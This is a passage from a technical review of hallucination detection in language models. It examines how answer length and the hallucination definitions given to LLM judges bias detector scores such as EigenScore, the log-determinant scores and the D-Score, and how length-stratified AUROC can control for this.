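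Refusals are another cause, since the judge labels them as hallucinations and they are typically much longer than one-word answers. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused often enough for this to matter. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, excluding refusals would lower the length baseline's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.686 to 0.57. But Mistral hardly ever refused on TriviaQA, where the length baseline scored 0.729, so refusals can't explain that result.

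The prompt matters too. Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral the same questions under four instructions and reported the answer lengths without a unit. The questions are apparently from TriviaQA, since the accuracy under the first instruction matches the accuracy on that dataset.

| Instruction | Mean length, correct | Mean length, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 29.5 | 65.7 | 0.697 |
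| In few words | 28.7 | 60.3 | 0.698 |
| No instruction on length | 104.2 | 140.7 | 0.634 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196.9 | 197.1 | 0.604 |

When Mistral is asked to be brief, its wrong answers are more than twice as long as its correct ones. Janiak and colleagues think it follows the instruction more reliably when it is confident, which fits the account in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*. When it is asked for detail, its correct and wrong answers are equally long. A long answer seems to be informative mainly when the model could have answered in a word or two.

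They also take the falling accuracy as a sign that length helps cause hallucination. But they say in their appendix that length is not a direct cause, and point out that models often answer more accurately after a long chain of reasoning. The experiment can't settle whether length is a cause, because the four instructions may change more than length and the judge may be stricter with long answers. Output may also have been capped, although the paper doesn't mention a cap. Half of the detailed answers have lengths between about 181 and 213, which is a suspiciously narrow range. A cap may have cut some answers off before they reached the point.

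A different experiment fits better with a common cause of longer answers and errors, in this case vaguer questions. Janiak and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be vaguer, and kept the instruction on answer length the same. Mistral's accuracy fell from 0.664 to 0.564, and the mean length of its correct answers rose from 29.0 to 48.4.

### Real signal or biased labels

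The judge's mistakes could still create part of the link. In the human study of 200 Mistral answers, the judge marked 24 of 130 correct answers as hallucinations. If length had no real connection with correctness and those 24 were the longest correct answers, the length baseline would, by my calculation, have an AUROC of about 0.70 on the judge's labels. Its actual AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open is lower, at 0.634 without examples and 0.664 with them.

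That is the worst case, and there is no reason to think the judge's errors correlate so strongly with length. Still, a judge that is right most of the time could produce the whole effect. Computing the length baseline's AUROC on the human labels would help check this, but Janiak and colleagues did not report that figure.

Human labels do show a link between length and hallucination in longer texts. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) included a token count among the detectors they ran on RAGTruth, where annotators marked unsupported passages. The token count averaged 0.69 over three models. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Some of this link follows from the labelling rule, because a single unsupported passage is enough for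 a response to count as hallucinated. RAGTruth also mixes three tasks, which may differ in length and error rate.

EigenScore averaged 0.44 on the same data, which is below chance. Its close link with length in short question answering evidently doesn't hold for every kind of text.

Agnimo and colleagues also tested short factual questions from PreciseWikiQA, using a Llama-3.1-70B judge and removing refusals. The token count and EigenScore both averaged 0.61, and semantic entropy averaged 0.68. For Mistral alone, the token count scored 0.64, EigenScore 0.68 and semantic entropy 0.74. Length therefore still predicts the judge's labels without refusals, but only modestly, and EigenScore does somewhat better for Mistral. Because the labels again come from a judge, these results don't rule out a judge's bias against long answers.

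How well length detects hallucinations also depends on how much answer lengths vary. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 across all models. On targeted questions, where all the answers are short, its AUROC was 0.449.

I think length is probably a real but shallow signal in short question answering. When asked to be brief, a model tends to write more if it is uncertain, and this seems well enough supported. But the size of the signal when the labels are accurate is unknown, and 0.6 to 0.7 may be too high.

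### Why length ranked last elsewhere

This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Santilli and colleagues, in which length baselines ranked last under an LLM judge. The two studies share a model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and three datasets.

The two studies conflict much less when only the measures they share are compared. Santilli and colleagues counted the tokens or characters of one answer, whereas Janiak and colleagues also used the mean and standard deviation of length over ten samples. Both studies tested perplexity and semantic entropy. In the results of Janiak and colleagues, the length of one answer ranks below both for Llama, with and without examples. For Mistral, it beats perplexity, by 0.058 with examples and 0.074 without, but not semantic entropy. A measure can also rank last and still have an AUROC well above 0.5.

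The prompts probably explain some of the remaining difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which removes the contrast between a one-word answer from a confident model and a sentence from an unsure one. The length of a refusal would also stand out less if every other answer is a sentence. They did not test Llama, the model that refused most often, and their SQuAD prompts included the passage containing the answer, whereas Janiak and colleagues left the passage out.

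Sampling is a less likely explanation, because Santilli and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and Janiak and colleagues generated the scored answer at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always does the same. Running both prompts on the Mistral model used in both studies, with the same judge and questions, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

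## Why log-determinant scores still depend on length after division by the token count

Sriramanan and colleagues divide LLM-Check's Hidden Score and Attention Score by the number of tokens to remove the direct effect of length. This works only if late tokens add as much to the total as early ones. In simple models of both scores, late tokens add less, so the average falls as the text gets longer. Because a high score is meant to indicate a hallucination, a long text would look more reliable than a short one.

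### Three idealised calculations

These calculations use simplified texts. The numbers are not measurements of any language model.

For the Hidden Score, suppose that all m token vectors have the same squared length s, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of them is c, with c between 0 and 1. The matrix HᵀH then has s in every diagonal entry and sc everywhere else. One of its eigenvalues is s(1 − c + mc), for the direction the vectors share, and the other m − 1 are all s(1 − c). Adding up the logarithms and dividing by m gives

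Hidden Score = log s + log(1 − c) + (1/m) log(1 + mc/(1 − c))

Only the last term contains m. It is positive and shrinks towards zero as the text grows. With s = 1 and c = 0.9, the score falls from −1.85 at 10 tokens to −2.23 at 100.

The determinant measures volume, and each new vector contributes only through the part that earlier vectors don't already cover. The first vector contributes log 1, or 0, to the log-determinant. The second points mostly the same way and contributes −1.66. The tenth contributes −2.20, and later ones approach −2.30. The first few tokens therefore raise the average, but by less in a longer text, so the score falls as length increases. If all the vectors were perpendicular (c = 0), every token would contribute the same amount and the score wouldn't depend on length.

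For the Attention Score, suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token j then gives itself a weight of 1/j, and the score is

Attention Score = −(1/m) log(m!)

If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the log-determinant divided by the token count would fall from −1.51 at 10 tokens to −3.64 at 100. In long texts, doubling the length would lower this score by about 0.7, whereas the scores of the true and false titles in LLM-Check's dinosaur example differed by 0.43. Real attention is far from uniform, and a head that always gave the current token a fifth of its weight would score −1.61 at any length. But each token's attention weights must add up to 1, and that total is divided among more tokens later in the text.

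The effective rank depends on length in the opposite direction. It is the exponential of an entropy, and the entropy of m shares can't exceed log m, so the effective rank can't exceed m. In the idealised text with c = 0.9, it rises slowly:

| Tokens | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.85 | −1.51 | 1.65 |
| 20 | −2.04 | −2.12 | 1.81 |
| 50 | −2.18 | −2.97 | 2.02 |
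| 100 | −2.23 | −3.64 | 2.18 |

The last column uses the eigenvalues of HᵀH. Subtracting the average token vector first, as is normal when computing a covariance matrix, removes the shared direction and leaves m − 1 equal eigenvalues. The effective rank of the same text is then m − 1, so it rises from 9 to 99 as m goes from 10 to 100. Real token vectors are much less regular, but a rising effective rank fits the strong positive correlations with length that *The Illusion of Progress* reports.

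The Hidden Score model fits the measured correlations less well. It predicts that LogDet falls with length, but LogDet falls only slightly for Llama and rises for Mistral. The link with length may be weak because m in LLM-Check counts the prompt as well as the answer. Without a prompt, lengthening an answer from 2 tokens to 20 lowers the idealised Hidden Score from −0.83 to −2.04. After a 40-token prompt, the same change lowers it only from −2.16 to −2.20. That doesn't explain the rise for Mistral, where later tokens may have longer or more varied vectors than the Hidden Score model assumes. Because m includes the prompt, a longer question can also change the score even if the answer stays the same.

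### When software leaves out the division

Some software omits the division by the token count. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* adds up the logarithms of the self-attention weights, and the formula that Agnimo and colleagues took from this toolkit divides only by the number of heads. That formula also reverses the sign, so low self-attention counts as a warning of hallucination, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues associated it with high self-attention. Under uniform attention, the formula gives log(m!) for m tokens, which rises from 15 at 10 tokens to 364 at 100.

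Agnimo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between this score and the number of tokens in the response, averaged over their models and datasets. They suggest that the summation may be the cause. The sum also includes the input, which averages about 700 tokens on RAGTruth, and the correlation might have been higher if the sum had covered only the response. For Llama-2-13B on that dataset, the score had an AUROC of 0.69, the best of the 46 detectors they tested, but the token count alone had 0.75. This result is only weak evidence about LLM-Check's own Attention Score, which has the opposite sign and depends on length differently.

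*U-Space* (2026) tests sums and averages of scores based on token probabilities. It inserts up to 20,000 filler tokens into the model's reasoning about the question "What color is snow?" while keeping the prediction fixed. Summed scores grow with every added token, and averaged scores drift towards the filler's value per token. An average can therefore change with length even when a token's position has no effect, because the added tokens differ from the original ones. For example, padding an answer with predictable words would lower its perplexity.

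### Repeated and shortened answers

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats and colleagues made edits that happen to change length a great deal. They started with 550 correct question-answer pairs: 400 on multiplication, 70 on the years of historical events, and 80 on how often a word occurs in a list. A typical response was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They ran each question and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without having it generate any text, and computed the scores at all 32 layers.

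They simulated incoherence by repeating the response with inconsistent answers. The strongest version had four copies, and only the last had the right answer. They simulated incompleteness by cutting the response short and adding an end-of-text token. The strongest version kept 70% of the response. They also tested matrix entropy, which is the logarithm of an effective rank, so the two have the same AUROC. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest versions, counting the edited responses as hallucinations.

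| Edit | Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Hidden Score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Repeated | Attention Score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Repeated | Matrix entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cut short | Hidden Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Cut short | Attention Score | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Cut short | Matrix entropy | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

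An AUROC of 0 means that every repeated response scores below every correct one, the reverse of the intended order. These results come from the best layer in each case, so the Hidden Score ranked repeated responses almost entirely the wrong way round at every layer.

Length alone predicts the pattern that Yeats and colleagues attribute to the type of hallucination. They conclude that the Hidden Score and Attention Score respond to incompleteness, and matrix entropy to incoherence. But repetition also makes the text longer, which should lower the Hidden Score and Attention Score and raise matrix entropy, and shortening the text should do the reverse. Of the 18 domain-level results, 17 go in the predicted direction, and the exception is matrix entropy on shortened counting answers, at 0.50.

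For a 10-token question and a 20-token response, four copies lower the idealised Hidden Score from −2.12 to −2.23, and cutting the response to 14 tokens plus an end-of-text token raises it to −2.09. These predicted changes are small, but they could still separate the two groups because templated multiplication responses differ from one another only in their numbers.

This reading is an inference, because Yeats and colleagues did not vary length separately. Repetition also adds vectors that nearly duplicate earlier ones, which add very little volume at any length. A repeated token may attend to its earlier copy instead of itself, which would lower the Attention Score.

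Another of their edits suggests that duplication has a large effect on the scores. Every response quotes its question, so the question's words normally occur twice. When the researchers paired each response with a question from a different domain, the duplication disappeared. The pooled data still contained the three kinds of question in roughly equal numbers, so the average length should have changed little. Yet the AUROC was 0.94 for the Hidden Score and 0.96 for the Attention Score. The Hidden Score's best layer was the first, where hidden states still depend mostly on the individual words, so the score probably reflected the missing repetition more than the irrelevance of the answer.

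A single word's content can also affect the score more than the length it adds. Inserting "not" before the answer adds about one token, which should lower the Hidden Score slightly. But on multiplication, the score at the best layer rose so consistently that the AUROC was 0.99.

Two more sets of responses would help to separate these effects. Four copies that all give the right answer would isolate the effect of the inconsistency, and the same amount of new, true text would add length without duplication.

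### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

The wrong-number edits keep length almost constant, because only the answer's digits change. For the largest errors, the Attention Score had an AUROC of 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting, but only 0.60 on the pooled data. Like the Hidden Score, it varies too much between domains to detect errors well when the domains are mixed.

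Length may be one of the differences between domains. A counting question lists the same word 3 to 12 times, and the response then quotes the whole list, so length and duplication vary far more among counting questions than among multiplications. The Hidden Score also varies much more among counting questions, which Yeats and colleagues attribute to the scale of the hidden states.

To reduce these differences, they compared each response with six altered copies, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the stated answer. They computed the score for each copy, then subtracted the copies' mean score from the original's and divided the result by the copies' standard deviation. A correct answer should score unusually low compared with its altered copies, while a wrong answer should score about the same as they do.

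On the pooled data with the smallest errors, this subtraction raised the Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the Attention Score's from 0.55 to 0.89. The copies share the original's question and wording and have almost the same number of tokens, so subtracting removes most of the effects of both length and topic. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing each effect.

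It does show that the hidden states contain much more information about these errors than the raw scores suggest. But the test was easy, because a program can alter a number automatically and the six copies always include the right answer when a count is wrong by one. For names or free-form answers, Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model to find the part that needs checking. Someone would also have to choose plausible alternatives of similar length.

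### The ceiling on the D-Score

The D-Score, a newer hidden-state detector, is the number of singular values of the token matrix that are at least 1/τ times the largest one, where τ is a fixed tolerance. A text with T tokens has at most T singular values, so its D-Score can't exceed T, which is also the upper limit of the effective rank.

In *D-Score* (July 2026), Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that sequence length can influence the range of their detector's scores, and that long, varied or complex texts could produce high scores without any hallucination. They recommend reporting results by length to check whether the score partly reflects differences in text length, but they don't report such results or include a length baseline.

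This makes the D-Score's advantage over the Hidden Score hard to interpret. On FAVA, the D-Score's AUROC was 0.629 for Llama-2-7B, 0.670 for Llama-3-8B and 0.639 for Vicuna-7B, 0.04 to 0.10 higher than the Hidden Score's. Longer texts in FAVA and RAGTruth are more likely to count as hallucinated, so if the D-Score rises with length on these texts and the Hidden Score falls, length alone would raise the D-Score's AUROC relative to the Hidden Score's.

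However, a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a higher score. In the idealised text with c = 0.9, the largest singular value grows from 3.0 at 10 tokens to 9.5 at 100, while all the others stay at 0.32. With a tolerance of 20, the D-Score is 10 for the short text and 1 for the long one. The D-Score's actual relationship with length has to be measured.

### How EigenScore can follow length without counting tokens

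EigenScore's formula contains no token count and uses only the last token of each sampled answer. Its measured correlation with length is still above 0.8 for both models in *The Illusion of Progress*.

One possible explanation is that longer sampled answers are less likely to repeat each other word for word. Identical samples have the same last-token hidden state, so ten samples with only three different wordings can produce at most three eigenvalues above the floor of 0.001. Each extra token gives the wording another chance to change. If each token has a 95% chance of following the most likely wording, about 90% of two-token samples will match that wording exactly, but fewer than 40% of 20-token samples will.

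Ten paraphrases of one correct answer could get a much higher EigenScore than ten exact copies of it. "It is Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa" should have similar but not identical hidden states, and the logarithm magnifies small differences when eigenvalues are near their lower bound. For example, raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much to EigenScore as raising one from 0.1 to 1.

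This mechanism would stop working for long texts, because ten samples of 200 tokens each will almost always be worded differently from one another. That fits the results of Agnimo and colleagues on RAGTruth, where responses average 194 tokens. For Llama-2-13B, the model on which the token count did so well, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

But the mechanism is unproven, because the correlations that Janiak and colleagues report would look the same if an unsure model wrote longer and more varied answers.

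*Generation Space Size* (2025) provides evidence against a simpler explanation, that longer prompts raise the score. It uses a version of EigenScore to estimate how many different responses a prompt allows, on data where a longer prompt sometimes allows more responses and sometimes fewer. The score's correlation with prompt length was inconsistent across models. The test did not cover answer length.

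Researchers could test this directly with questions for which a model gives the same answer in all ten samples. They could ask for only the answer in one run and for a full sentence in another, then compare the EigenScores. If the sentences scored higher, the extra wording would be the likely cause, since the answer would be the same in both runs.

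## When the LLM judge also penalises longer answers: Valjakka et al.

The re-evaluations described so far replaced overlap labels with an LLM judge's labels. This removes the length bias only if the judge accepts correct answers that contain more than the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues found that this depends heavily on how the judge's prompt defines a hallucination. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 sound answers as hallucinations under one definition and 40 under another.

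### Two definitions of a hallucination

One of their questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that the city is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is true but not in the reference answer.

*Reference faithfulness* counts this answer as a hallucination, because one of its claims has no support in the reference. *Factual correctness* does not, because nothing in the answer is false. To state this formally, treat an answer a as a set of claims and call the reference R. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts c. With 1 meaning a hallucination,

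- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is specific, checkable and false.

The two definitions give the same label to most simple answers:

| Answer (reference: "Melbourne") | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
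| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| I am not sure | 0 | 0 |

Testing for faithfulness makes sense when a model summarises a document, because the document should support everything in the summary. But a one-word reference supports almost nothing, so nearly any added claim makes the answer count as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* follows neither definition, since it labels a refusal as a hallucination. Other benchmarks use different definitions again. The annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), for example, mark an otherwise sound answer as "no hallucination" even if part of it is inaccurate, so they could accept the Queensland answer.

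### One set of answers, seven judges

Valjakka and colleagues drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and 99 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered all 300. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness and found 401 hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.808.

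Seven language models then judged the same answers under three prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and prohibited outside knowledge. The factual prompt counted a detail missing from the reference as a hallucination only if it was false, and gave the judge a series of yes-or-no steps. The third prompt added steps to the factual one but brought no consistent improvement.

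The table shows the change from the faithfulness prompt to the factual prompt. The first two columns give total counts across all three answering models.

| Judge | Sound answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa on Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
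| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the most capable judges in the table, but they behaved very differently under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations. It may have followed the instruction more literally, in which case these labels are errors only if the goal was to measure factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have accepted true details despite the instruction. Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open. Choosing a more capable judge doesn't determine whether it will assess faithfulness or factual correctness.

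The factual prompt also led every judge to miss more hallucinations. The increase was small for most judges, but Llama-3-8B went from missing about a quarter of them to missing nearly two thirds. All the judges, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a check on six simple cases, so passing such a check doesn't show that a model can apply the rule to real answers.

The two prompts differ in layout as well as definition. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a version of each definition in the other's layout and gave all four prompts to GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas over all 900 answers:

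| Definition | Short prompt | Prompt with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The definition matters far more than the layout, though the definition here includes the rule about outside knowledge, which appears in both faithfulness prompts and in neither factual one. Nobody ran this four-way test on GPT-5.4, so its jump from 0.021 to 0.619 could be partly due to layout, but the GPT-5-mini results make it unlikely that layout is the main cause.

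### Why ROUGE-L now misses hallucinations

ROUGE-L seems to err in opposite directions in the two studies. In the human study in *The Illusion of Progress*, nearly all its errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations. On the answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, it more often missed hallucinations. It missed 195 of 401, and marked 63 of 499 sound answers as hallucinations.

The difference comes mostly from the threshold, which was 0.3 in *The Illusion of Progress*. Valjakka and colleagues instead chose the threshold that agreed best with the human labels, and tested it on separate answers. It was about 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, whose answers were longer. With a one-word reference, a correct answer can have at most 5 words and still be labelled correct at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 27 at 0.07 and 65 at 0.03.

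A threshold that low also accepts wrong answers that share almost no words with the reference. For a question about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, the reference is "The Catcher in the Rye". A 40-word answer that named the wrong book but contained the word "the" would have an F1 of at least 0.04 and pass the 0.03 threshold.

Even with tuned thresholds, ROUGE-L's kappa was only 0.35 to 0.47. The papers that introduced the detectors used thresholds of 0.3 or higher, so over-labelling is the error that matters for their results.

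A natural language inference model did even worse. Valjakka and colleagues used it to check whether the reference implied the answer, which is close to a literal test of faithfulness. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it marked 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinations.

### Other metrics and other prompts

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared several automatic metrics with the labels of two existing benchmarks, Begin and HaluEval. In Begin, people labelled dialogue responses based on a supplied text. HaluEval pairs true answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated. An LLM judge did best on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.74 (this F1 measures classification accuracy, not word overlap). Guessing would give between 0.50 and 0.56. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies the model as GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the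 labels in *The Illusion of Progress*.

On HaluEval's question answering, the judge scored 0.66, while Q², a metric that generates questions from a response and checks the answers against the source text, scored 0.87. But Q² scored below chance on Begin. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that no metric they tested works across all tasks.

They also show how a useless metric can look good. On one part of Begin, a trained consistency checker labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinations. Its weighted F1 was still 0.75 because most of the responses really were hallucinations, but its kappa would have been about zero.

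Kulkarni and colleagues' judge prompts have the same problem that Valjakka and colleagues describe. Judges chose among five options, one of which was that the answer contains everything in the reference plus more, and is fully consistent with it. Kulkarni and colleagues counted such answers as hallucinations. That suits Begin, where a response is supposed to stay within the supplied text. But they used the same rule for TruthfulQA, where they wanted to measure factual correctness. Their comparison with existing labels doesn't include TruthfulQA, so it can't show how many true answers the rule rejected there.

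Recent judge prompts still differ in how they treat extra content. One in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) forbids any claim that the supplied context doesn't support, and adds that a short factual response should be rated above a longer one with unsupported claims. These rules are reasonable when the context is a long document but would be harmful when it is a one-word reference. The judge in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also compares the answer only with the reference, but it is meant to accept some extra wording.

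In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. The annotator had followed the same guidelines as the judge, so the figure shows that the judge applied them well. It doesn't show whether the guidelines were the right ones, because two graders who both reject true details would agree just as closely.

### How far to trust the human labels

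All the error counts above use the first annotator's labels as the ground truth. The second annotator disagreed on nearly 10% of the answers they both labelled, and Valjakka and colleagues did not resolve those disagreements. They also kept no record of how often annotators looked something up.

Some of the remaining gap between judges and people comes from unfinished answers. A cap of 96 or 128 tokens cut off 258 of the 900 answers, mostly on TruthfulQA. Under the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the first annotator on complete answers, close to the second annotator's 0.83. On the cut-off answers, the judges' kappas fell to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the second annotator's fell only to 0.75.

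Errors in the human labels can also make a judge look less accurate than it is. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined cases in two summarisation datasets where two language models gave the same label and the original human label differed. Two people reviewed up to 100 such cases per dataset and judged that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of cases in one dataset and 73% in the other. The models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. Some of the judge's apparent errors in the 900-answer set could likewise be annotator errors.

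The answers came from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all the questions were in English with short reference answers. The details that a larger model adds are probably true more often, so a faithfulness prompt might mislabel even more of its answers, but Valjakka and colleagues did not test this.

### Deleting the extra detail

The prompt comparison shows that the definition matters, but not which parts of an answer lead the judge to reject it. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question, without adding, reordering or rewriting any words. People then checked the results and threw out two in which the deletion had gone wrong.

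The full answer to the Salinger question named *The Catcher in the Rye*, then described its plot and reputation. The shortened version kept only the title and the words around it. Across the remaining 138 answers, the mean length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

GPT-5-mini judged both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It marked 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%) as hallucinations. The deletion changed the label from hallucination to correct in 45 cases and from correct to hallucination in 4.

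This is good evidence that extra text causes many of the false alarms. It doesn't show whether the cause is the unsupported claims or the length itself, because the deletion both removed claims and shortened the answers. Some of the deleted text, such as a model's remarks about being an AI assistant, made no claim about the world. Repeating the test with the factual prompt, which allows the judge to accept true details, would show whether the effect disappears.

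### What a strict judge could do to a detector's score

Whether the judge penalises the length or the unsupported detail matters little for evaluating detectors, because either way it is more likely to label the longer version of a correct answer a hallucination. Overlap labels created mutual bias in the same way, so a strict judge can bring back the problem that researchers introduced it to solve.

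A rough calculation shows how much this bias could distort AUROC. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. Suppose the judge also catches every wrong answer but mislabels 52.9% of long correct answers and 23.2% of short ones, the rates for GPT-5-mini in the deletion test. A length baseline then gets an AUROC of 0.59 instead of 0.50, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to length drops to 0.72. This distortion is far smaller than in the worst cases with ROUGE-L.

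Nobody has measured this effect on real detectors. Valjakka and colleagues audited the labels but did not re-score EigenScore, the log-determinant scores or any other detector, and they report no length baseline. Their released data includes the human labels and each answer's token count, so a length baseline would take only minutes to compute. The Hidden Score and Attention Score would need one pass of a model over each answer, while EigenScore would need new samples. Testing detectors against GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for Mistral would be uninformative, because only three answers would count as correct.

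The results in *The Illusion of Progress* are probably less affected than the faithfulness figures suggest. Its judge prompt includes a worked example that marks an answer as correct even though it adds the character he played and the film series to the reference answer, "Robert Downey Jr." In the human study, that judge mislabelled 18% of the correct answers. GPT-5-mini mislabelled 51% under the faithfulness prompt and 12% under the factual one. The answers and annotation rules differ too much for a close comparison, but the paper's judge seems to behave more like GPT-5-mini under the factual prompt. However, the paper's prompt has no example of a right answer with a false detail added, so it's unclear how the judge treated such answers.

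A judge could also favour long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked models which of two responses was better, and found that three of them preferred longer responses even when the extra text was filler. Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Choosing the better response is a different task from labelling hallucinations, but a judge that also favoured length when labelling would accept too many long wrong answers. Detectors whose scores track answer length would then look worse than they are.

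Even with the factual prompt, a judge isn't equally reliable at every length. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The other four judges also disagreed more as answers got longer. Valjakka and colleagues don't split these disagreements into false alarms and misses at each length, and the effect on detector scores depends on that split. If most disagreements on long answers are false alarms, a length baseline scores higher. If the judge makes equal numbers of both mistakes on answers of similar length, the length baseline's AUROC stays the same, but a detector that finds real errors still loses some of its measured advantage.

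## Measuring what remains when length is held fixed

Even with accurate labels, a detector can get a good AUROC just by following answer length. Researchers have four ways to check for this.

| Control | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length baseline in the results table | Does the detector beat a token count? | A detector can lose to length and still hold other evidence |
| Length-stratified AUROC | Can the detector tell right from wrong among answers of similar length? | Wide bins leave some length signal, and narrow bins leave few pairs |
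| Regression of the score on length | What is left after subtracting the length trend? | The trend may not be a straight line |
| Adding the detector to a classifier that already uses length | Does the detector improve on length? | It needs held-out data and a good model of length |

The length baseline and the added-value test suit someone who wants to use a detector, since that person can easily count tokens. Length-stratified AUROC and regression are better for testing whether hidden states contain signs of error, because they remove the part of the score that length could explain.

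### Comparing only answers of similar length

Length-stratified AUROC sorts the answers into bins by length and compares each hallucinated answer only with the correct answers in its own bin. If bin b has h_b hallucinated answers, c_b correct answers and an AUROC of A_b, then

stratified AUROC = Σ_b h_b c_b A_b / Σ_b h_b c_b

The product h_b c_b is the number of pairs in the bin. The result is therefore the share of same-bin pairs that the detector ranks correctly, counting ties as half. A bin with only one kind of answer has no pairs, so it doesn't affect the result.

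Suppose two of ten 2-token answers are hallucinated, and eight of ten 12-token answers are. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives 100 pairs. A token count ranks 64 of these pairs correctly and 4 incorrectly, and ties on 32, so its AUROC is 0.80. With one bin per length, only the 32 tied pairs remain, and its AUROC is 0.50.

A second hypothetical detector, an "error finder", ranks three quarters of pairs correctly regardless of their lengths. A third ranks by length first and uses the error finder to break ties.

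| Detector | All pairs | Same-length pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Error finder | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Length, then error finder | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In an ordinary results table, the error finder scores lower than the token count. But combining the two raises the AUROC from 0.80, for the token count alone, to 0.88, so the error finder has information that the token count lacks.

Stratifying also partly protects against faulty labels. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the labelling rule marked all 25 long correct answers as hallucinations. The long bin therefore has no answers labelled correct and is excluded, while every label in the short bin is right. The length baseline falls from 0.83 to 0.50, and the good detector rises from 0.70 to its true value of 0.80, but these results describe only short answers.

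Real answers vary in length, so each bin has to cover a range, and longer answers within a bin can still be wrong more often. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) scored answers from groups of language models that discuss a question, and checked correctness by comparing final answers or running code. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663 over 20 settings, and still had 0.560 within length quartiles. A detector that scores 0.56 within quartiles may therefore be detecting only length. Sequence probability scored barely higher, at 0.584 within quartiles. Scoring length alone within the same bins is an easy way to see how much length signal they leave.

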